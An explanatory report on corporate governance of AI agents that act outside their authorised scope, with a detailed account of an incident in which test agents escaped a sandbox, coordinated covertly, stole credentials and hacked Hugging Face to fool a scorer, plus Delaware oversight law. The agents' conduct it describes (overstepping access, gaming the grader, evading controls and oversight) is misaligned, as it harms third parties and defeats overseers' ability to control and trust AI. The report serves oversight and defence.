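# How boards and audit committees oversee AI agents that act outside their authorised scope

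## What does it mean for an AI agent to exceed its scope, and who in a company answers for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending payments or changing files, with little or no approval of each step. Companies use agents to pay invoices, answer customers, write code and manage computer systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Some agents have done things that nobody in the company approved. Responsibility for dealing with this falls partly to the board of directors, the audit committee (independent directors who oversee financial reporting, internal controls and the auditors, and often other risks) and the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer). What they should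 do depends a good deal on what went wrong, because "unauthorised" covers several different problems.

An AI agent can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. It excludes ordinary chatbots and asks only about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This gives directors a workable test now that suppliers call so many products agents.

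There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In most definitions, a person states a goal and the software works out the steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, shows why this matters by comparing agents with conventional software and employees. Conventional software stops when an invoice falls outside its rules, and an employee who notices something odd asks somebody. An agent may find a way to carry on, and it works at the speed of software.

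### How a company gives an agent authority

An agent's authority has several parts, often granted by different people. Someone in the business writes instructions in ordinary language. An engineer supplies the logins and secret keys that let the agent use other systems. Finance may set a spending limit. Someone also decides which steps a human must approve. IMDA describes a range of human oversight, from a person who approves everything to a person who only watches.

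Usually only an agent's instructions describe its job. The rest of its setup determines its access, which companies tend to grant in whatever way is quickest. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two NIST specialists describe how employees lend agents their own passwords, developers give them long-lived keys that open a whole service, and employees run agents on laptops under their own accounts. Each of these practices gives the agent more access than its task needs. The standard remedy is "least privilege", meaning the minimum access that a job requires. But in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set that minimum when the agent's necessary actions are not fully predictable in advance.

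An agent's authorised scope is the tasks, data, systems, spending and counterparties that the company has approved for it. This differs from its permissions, which are what its accounts, keys and network access technically let it do.

In a hypothetical example, a company that makes kitchen equipment uses an agent to pay suppliers. The finance director authorises the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 each if they match a purchase order and come from existing suppliers. It must send everything else to a person. The engineer who sets it up copies the access of a clerk who has just left, which covers payments up to $50,000, new suppliers and changes to suppliers' bank details. When a genuine invoice for $12,000 is about to incur a late fee, the agent pays the invoice.

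The payment system raises no alert. The account is valid, the amount is under the technical limit and the log shows a normal payment. The payment is still a scope breach, meaning an action an agent takes outside its authorised scope, whether or not its technical permissions allowed it. The system checked the agent's permission but had no record of its scope.

Lowering the limit to $5,000 would have stopped that payment, but a spending limit cannot capture everything the finance director intended. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that the work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes a smaller case, in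 which a procurement agent is supposed only to suggest suppliers but emails one of them for a quote.

A company that never wrote down an agent's scope will struggle to say whether the agent exceeded it. Many companies seem to be in that position. When Help Net Security's respondents named their two main controls for AI, about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security firm Illumio, told the site that companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, but rarely reach that point.

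### Four cases that need different responses

The simplest case is an agent with more access than it needs. The kitchen company's agent corrects a supplier's bank details because the clerk's old account allows it. The company gave the agent that access by accident, so the agent bypassed no controls. In response, somebody removes the access, checks what the agent did with it, and finds out which other agents received a copy of the same account.

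It is more serious when an agent gets round a control. Suppose the payment system refuses anything over $50,000, and the agent settles an $80,000 invoice in two payments of $40,000. The company had set a limit, and it failed. The NIST specialists warn that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten login. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts the best-known example, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Closing the one gap is probably not enough, because the same agent may get round other controls too. The company has to check whether those controls would hold, and it has good reason to keep the agent switched off while it does.

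An agent can stay within its permissions and still defeat the purpose of its task, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause restarts. The payments agent, if told to eliminate late fees, might pay every matching invoice as soon as it arrives, including invoices for damaged goods. According to an IDM article on a white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia, such failures look like normal operations while they are happening.

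Whether this third case is a scope breach is debatable. The agent stayed within its approval if that was only a list of tasks and limits, but not if it included the reason for the task. Either way, cutting the agent's access does little good on its own, because the goal is faulty and somebody in the business has to rewrite it.

In the last case, an outsider hijacks the agent. One way is prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice, and the agent follows them. Another is to come in through a connected tool. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.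 NIST treats such attacks separately from misbehaviour by models that nobody has tampered with, and a company should too, because a hijacking is a cyberattack. The attacker may still be inside the company's systems, stolen credentials may still work elsewhere, and the law may require the company to notify people outside it.

In practice these cases overlap. A hijacking does more damage when the agent has more access than it needs. A payment to the wrong bank account can look the same in the log whether the agent made a mistake or a criminal steered it, so a company should treat its first classification of an incident as a guess.

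### Who does what

An AI agent cannot answer for its actions, so responsibility falls to people in the company. *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), non-binding professional advice from the accounting firm KPMG, sets out part of how that responsibility is divided. According to KPMG, the board governs the authority that the company delegates to its agents, and management must define the limits of that authority and be able to show that they work in practice. Audit committees should make sure that the design of controls keeps up with the use of agents.

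The kitchen company's board therefore asks whether management knows which agents the company has, what they may do and who can stop them. It expects to be told when something serious goes wrong, but it does not choose the $5,000 limit. In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, directors also have a legal duty of oversight that goes beyond any accounting firm's recommendations.

Management runs the agents, but holding "management" responsible is too vague to be much use after an incident. Nandakumara suggested to Help Net Security that the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for the outcome, while the chief information security officer should answer for the guardrails, including how quickly the company can stop the agent. The finance director would then answer for the $12,000 payment, and the security chief for the clerk's old account. This is one executive's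 opinion, but it seems right, mainly because it stops a business unit from treating its own decision as a technical fault.

The audit committee is most concerned with internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to ensure that the company's accounts are reliable. An agent that pays suppliers is part of those procedures. Internal audit, the company's own testing staff, checks whether controls work, and it normally reports directly to the audit committee so that the managers under review cannot hide the results. A good test here would compare a sample of the agent's payments with the scope that the finance director approved, because comparing them with the system's technical limits would have found nothing wrong.

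The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements and, at larger US listed companies, on internal control over financial reporting. It gives no general opinion on whether the company's AI agents behave as they should. KPMG notes that in many situations the risk may be greater outside financial reporting, for instance in hiring or credit decisions. The external auditor may never examine the agents used for such decisions.

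The general counsel advises management and the board on what the law requires, but the general counsel's client is the company itself. This matters when the manager who approved the agent would prefer to play down the incident.

Companies also look to the supplier to take responsibility. OpenAI says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells agents, so this view serves its interests, and the law on liability is less clear-cut. It is still the right starting assumption within the company that deployed the agent, since only that company knows what it authorised.

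This division of roles works only if each agent has an owner, and many have none. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, describes a survey in which only 15% of organisations could name an owner for more than three quarters of their agents. Assigning responsibility is even harder when agents work in a chain. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a wrong payment produced by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, where each handles a narrow part of the task and nobody can easily tell which step caused the error.

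### How often it happens

Most of the numbers come from surveys that technology vendors commissioned. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) discloses that the security company Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. TechInformed reported on a survey by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a study by Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security. *AI-Agent sprawl*, in the Polish outlet Wprost, covers a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells tools for governing AI. IBM, which sells AI technology and consulting, commissioned the survey in Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*.

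| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
| EMA for Cequence, via TechInformed | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with 1,000 or more staff that use or are evaluating agents | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
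| Salt Labs, via ITPro | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected action in the past 12 months that was not intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |
| Harris Poll for Dataiku, via Wprost | 685 chief information officers in eight countries, July 2026 | An agent broke company policy and harmed the business or its customers | 31% |
| Censuswide for IBM, via Market Business News | 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, September 2026 | An AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 80% |

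These percentages measure different things. Salt Labs counted suspicions and actions that were merely unexpected. IBM's figure covers data exposure and security breaches as well as agent failures, and it measures how often incidents are escalated, so a high figure is partly a sign that escalation works. Sponsors also overstate their own results. Only 8% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions. On that basis, Zenity's chief executive said in the Alliance's press release that scope violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations," but the largest group of respondents had answered "occasionally or sometimes".

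The results are closer for incidents that caused actual harm. EMA's 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with 36% who reported a near miss, a breach that somebody caught before it did material damage. Dataiku's figure for policy breaches with harm is 31%. Two surveys with different sponsors and respondents therefore put the share of companies with harmful incidents at about three in ten, which deserves more weight than the headline figures. The estimate is still uncertain, because the share among Dataiku's British respondents was 53% and the published results don't really explain the gap.

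All five surveys count organisations rather than incidents. A company whose thousands of agents sent one stray email counts the same as a company that loses money every week, so these figures can't be used to work out how often a given agent will fail. They also depend on what respondents can see, and some companies that reported no incident may have missed one. In Help Net Security's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only 12.5% of the Salt Labs respondents could consistently trace an agent's whole path from instruction to outcome.

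Most agents still do basic work. Das and Aryan (2026), in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, cite a study of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. If that is typical, companies are reporting these incidents while they still tightly restrict most of their agents.

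## What happened in the best documented incidents?

The best record of how a company comes to miss a scope breach is from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI has published a minute-by-minute timeline, and outside researchers have examined more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. This record shows how the breach was missed, whereas surveys can only count the companies that have had one. The case is unusual because OpenAI builds the models it was testing and had deliberately left off safeguards that its customers get. The management failures are more ordinary, in that staff saw early signs but nobody senior connected them.

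### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was authorised only to solve its own task, alone, inside the sandbox.

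The trouble began in training, before these tests. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents started leaving each other notes in a shared internal software service in May. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as internet access that the company had disallowed. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

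This first signal mattered because OpenAI was still training the research model, and a model in training learns whatever behaviour earns it a reward. OpenAI later found that the model had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of its training runs. A response in late May might therefore have changed the model's behaviour as well as closing the gap.

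The second signal came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the message board and moving across the network through the shared service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that the scanning looked normal for a test meant to produce hacking. But the agents' targets were the programs in their tasks, not OpenAI's own network, and the responders had enough information to see the difference. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before.

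On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that service. The next day responders opened a security incident, found signs of the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw they had found, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart. This is probably the most useful fact in the record for a board of directors, because better detection would not have fixed the problem.

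Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises the decision of 27 June, but the restart on 7 July deserves at least as much attention. Stopping one run in June would have left the underlying weaknesses in place, whereas by 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a shared internal system. It repaired the software flaw and sent the same kind of agents back to the same kind of task, but it had not yet dealt with the agents' behaviour of looking for flaws. They were on the internet again by 8 July.

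### The intrusion, and the week in which OpenAI did not know

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server component to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

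OpenAI said at first that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

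The assignment was partly at fault. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had given very persistent agents a lot of computing time and work that some of them could not finish. It now says it is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification in that situation.

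The agents' written reasoning also clearly showed the scope breach as it was happening. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and arguably without authorisation. Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and declined to take part. OpenAI had software that could read such reasoning and raise an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

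Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned odd account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Much of the harm to OpenAI's own systems happened in that interval, when agents read 956 secrets from its credential store, including those of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator control of a computing cluster.

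On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI's systems also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and the two companies had been investigating the same event separately.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, only one day after it made the connection. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but neither the original statement nor the updates of 28 and 29 July mentioned the signals from May and June. OpenAI staff described the May activity on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and the company set out the decision of 27 June in its report three weeks later.

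### Stopping the agents and restarting the work

OpenAI withdrew the agents' access in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from launching, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and initially denied research workloads all outbound network access |
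| 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, and locked down the models' weights (the files that make up a trained model) |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed |

OpenAI had already revoked the agents' credentials once, on 5 July, but this did not keep them out, partly because agents could obtain or create new credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A company therefore has to cancel the accounts it issued to its agents and also look for any accounts the agents made and anything they stored. Ten days after the alert, OpenAI was still finding versions of the model to shut down.

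Restoring the work was slower. OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It gave safety research high priority. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not resume automatically.

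For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the models it planned to release next. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. The incident was only one reason for this, as OpenAI had separately found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities.

The conditions for restoring a workload covered its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. OpenAI has published less about who approved each restoration and on what evidence. An Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, raises the same problem about an earlier case. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of another model after the model got round its sandbox, and had restored access weeks later under new monitoring. OpenAI had tested the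 monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

The post's criticism that OpenAI made this decision without a formal standard for resuming seems fair. The replay was real evidence, but a company that hasn't set a pass mark beforehand can always decide that its results are good enough.

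### Who examined the case

OpenAI brought in outside counsel and experts to assist counsel, an arrangement that can put some of the experts' work under legal privilege. One of these experts, the security company CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's key findings and helped it identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied why the agents behaved as they did.

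For that study, two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far too much to read by hand, so they had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", do much of the analysis.

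OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers could flag important redactions, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other AI companies from inviting reviewers, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

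The summary on Redwood's site, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the period covered, which OpenAI set, as 7 to 13 July. The full report gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts the researchers reviewed date from 7 July or later.

The researchers' terms of reference excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers could explain what the agents did, but they had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. No outsider appears to have published a review of either decision, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

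### What the board's committee knew

Board oversight in this case falls to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. SecurityWeek describes the committee as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to halt the release of unsafe models. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

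The first public record of the committee's role in this incident is from 21 July, when OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August, OpenAI said its investigation and remediation had gone through its established safety governance processes, which include the committee.

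No public record appears to show when the committee first learned of the May and June signals. OpenAI's July and August accounts give no date. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the public did not know whether the committee had heard of the earlier sandbox failures or had played any role in the events leading up to the attack. It asked OpenAI to disclose how the company kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light and what the committee did in response.

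Going by OpenAI's account, if the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, the committee probably had no useful description of it by then. The committee may still have heard about the outage and the administrator-level compromise before the tests resumed. Nothing published settles either question.

The committee's power over model releases, its best-known power, would not have helped much because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware also give the committee authority over safety practices in model development. But part-time directors can only use that authority if somebody tells them what is happening inside the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to this oversight.

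### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August and worded its main admission differently in each. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". The second wording is right, given how much the responders had already worked out in June.

OpenAI promised to add four things to its incident plan. One is a set of triggers, graded by severity, for behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security controls. What staff saw in late May and on 27 June seems to fit the first two examples. The promised additions also include a protocol for passing on such reports and a clearer list of the teams that must respond.

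OpenAI's remaining promise was to make clear who can pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve restoration. This addresses the weakness that the restart exposed, but the public report does not name the people or positions responsible for these decisions.

The most concrete change is a 30-minute rule. When monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the staff seem to have needed a reason to stop.

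The rule applies to the most severe alerts. OpenAI aims to issue these within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, so an agent could run for about an hour before anybody stops it. That would still have been much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

All this depends on monitoring that was absent in July. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens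 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Replaying a known incident is an easy test of OpenAI's monitors, particularly because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve their detection of this sort of behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning is also open to a more basic doubt, because research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), some of it from Anthropic, found that models' written reasoning did not always reflect their actual goals.

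A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, which drew on the company's November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

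Containment failed again in September, two months after OpenAI began rebuilding it. But the escalation worked, and OpenAI now responded to an agent on the internet by halting for 11 days. The details come from OpenAI, but a halt that long is expensive enough to suggest that the new rules changed people's behaviour.

A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI presented its own version as early guidelines, with a framework still to come.

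### What critics say is missing

Complaints about disclosure began within days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the agents' traces so that any researcher could study them, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI later showed many of the transcripts to METR and Redwood. This partly met his request, but outsiders still depend on what those two organisations could read and publish.

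The August report also drew criticism from Forlini (2026), who noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it contained no code and none of the agents' messages, and was less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem. The point about messages is a little harsh, since OpenAI quoted several in the post it published the same day.

Forlini also complained that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. This complaint matters more for governance, because without the prompt nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the sandbox and leave other companies alone, or assumed that the sandbox would contain them.

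A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for the "extremely restrictive terms" of the outside review OpenAI had set up. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. If companies would not agree to this voluntarily, the commenter wanted legislation to require it for severe incidents.

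The largest gap in the account is who made the two decisions that let the tests continue, and why. The account gives only their dates and outcomes. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and evaluation, and it has not yet published that work.

### Other tests, and agents in ordinary use

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents that also arose in testing. After reviewing about 140,000 test runs, Anthropic said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as The Next Web reported. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to the news report *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity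 risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

In these two cases, people had mistakenly left the tests connected to the outside world, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through existing controls. The remedy is more routine. Someone should confirm that a test is cut off from the outside world before it starts. Meta's case is more complicated for directors because a contractor made the mistake with Meta's model. A company that checks only its own test environments would have missed it.

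The PocketOS and Binance cases arose in ordinary use. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a database at PocketOS. Incidents like this can happen without an advanced hacking model or an attacker, and are closer to what most companies should expect. OpenAI could shut down a test without affecting its products, but a company that loses live data has to recover it and keep serving customers while it works out what the agent did.

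Outside hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to a Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

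AI therefore does not account for the whole loss, but the case shows why a company should list its internal AI tools among the things an intruder might take over. A review of only whether Binance's tool behaved well when used by Binance's own staff would not have covered this risk.

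## What does the duty of oversight require of directors?

Any of these incidents could happen at a company whose directors have met their legal duties. In Delaware, directors breach their duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to have serious risks reported to them or by deliberately ignoring a warning. Shareholders who sue over such a breach usually lose. The test comes from court rulings, and two from 2026 show in some detail how much a board has to do.

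### How a board can breach the duty

Lawyers call these cases Caremark claims, after a 1996 case in Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over alleged payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders argued that the directors should have stopped the practice. Chancellor William Allen held that directors who did not know about wrongdoing are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable reporting system. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) quotes the passage. Allen thought a test this hard for shareholders to meet would probably benefit them, because capable people would still agree to join boards and have a reason to take the job seriously.

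The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can completely fail to put any reporting system or controls in place, or they can have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. In either case, directors breach the duty only if they know they are not doing their job.

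Directors can meet this duty even when the company's reporting system fails. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because employees did not report suspicious transactions, but the directors still won because the bank's reporting system was reasonable.

A court would therefore ask whether the kitchen company's directors had made a genuine effort to ensure that news of serious problems with agents could reach them. The directors would not be liable just because an agent paid a $12,000 invoice without authority, or because nobody told them about it.

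### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. A director who makes a badly informed decision may breach the duty of care, but only if the director was grossly negligent, which in Delaware means close to reckless. *Stone* placed oversight under the duty of loyalty. A director who knowingly neglects the job is disloyal, even without gaining personally.

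Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such clauses are routine, so shareholders have little to gain from proving that directors were careless. Directors can still owe damages for disloyalty or bad faith, which the clauses do not cover.

Suppose a director skims a report on the company's agents and misses a line saying that one of them has been opening customers' accounts without permission. That is careless, and the charter clause would probably protect the director from damages. It probably wouldn't protect a director who understood the line and suggested leaving it out of the next report.

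Officers owe a duty of oversight too, within their own areas of responsibility, since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's.

### Risks that a board cannot leave to management

Directors have a lot of freedom in designing a reporting system, but less when the risk is central to the company's business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no process for regularly hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed, although they had not shown that the directors ignored a specific warning. For a company that only makes ice cream, having no board-level system for food safety was enough to suggest bad faith.

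Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash, according to a guest article by corporate counsel Patrick Meson in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. The court let the claim proceed, and the parties reached a settlement that paid Boeing $237.5 million and required it to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

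Courts call such risks "mission-critical", and they vary by company. Meson's examples are money-laundering checks at a bank and content moderation at a social media platform. By that standard, the kitchen company's invoice agent probably doesn't qualify, but an agent that decides which of a bank's transactions to report to the authorities probably does. I think containing agents would also qualify at a company that trains them to hack, because a failure there could expose the company to the most serious legal claims it is likely to face.

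When a risk is mission-critical, the full board or a committee needs regular reports on it, rather than relying on managers to mention it when they see fit.

### Ignoring a warning

A claim that directors failed in their oversight belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. The board normally decides whether the company sues, but directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Shareholders can therefore bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company.

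Shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf without first asking the board to sue must show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should bring the case. One way is to show that those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. If the shareholders can't show that the directors lack impartiality, the court dismisses the suit before anyone gives evidence. Most oversight rulings come from this early stage, so they show what directors might be liable for if the shareholders' allegations are true.

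In January, McCormick (2026) let such a case go ahead in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*. Shareholders of eXp World Holdings, an online property brokerage, allege that two of its most successful salesmen drugged and raped colleagues at company events for years, and that directors knew and did almost nothing.

The alleged warnings were very clear. In October 2020, three executives, one of them a director, received an eleven-page memorandum describing at least seven incidents. By April 2022, one director had received reports from 20 people and had relayed outside lawyers' advice to commission an independent investigation. The company concedes that the board knew of the misconduct by then.

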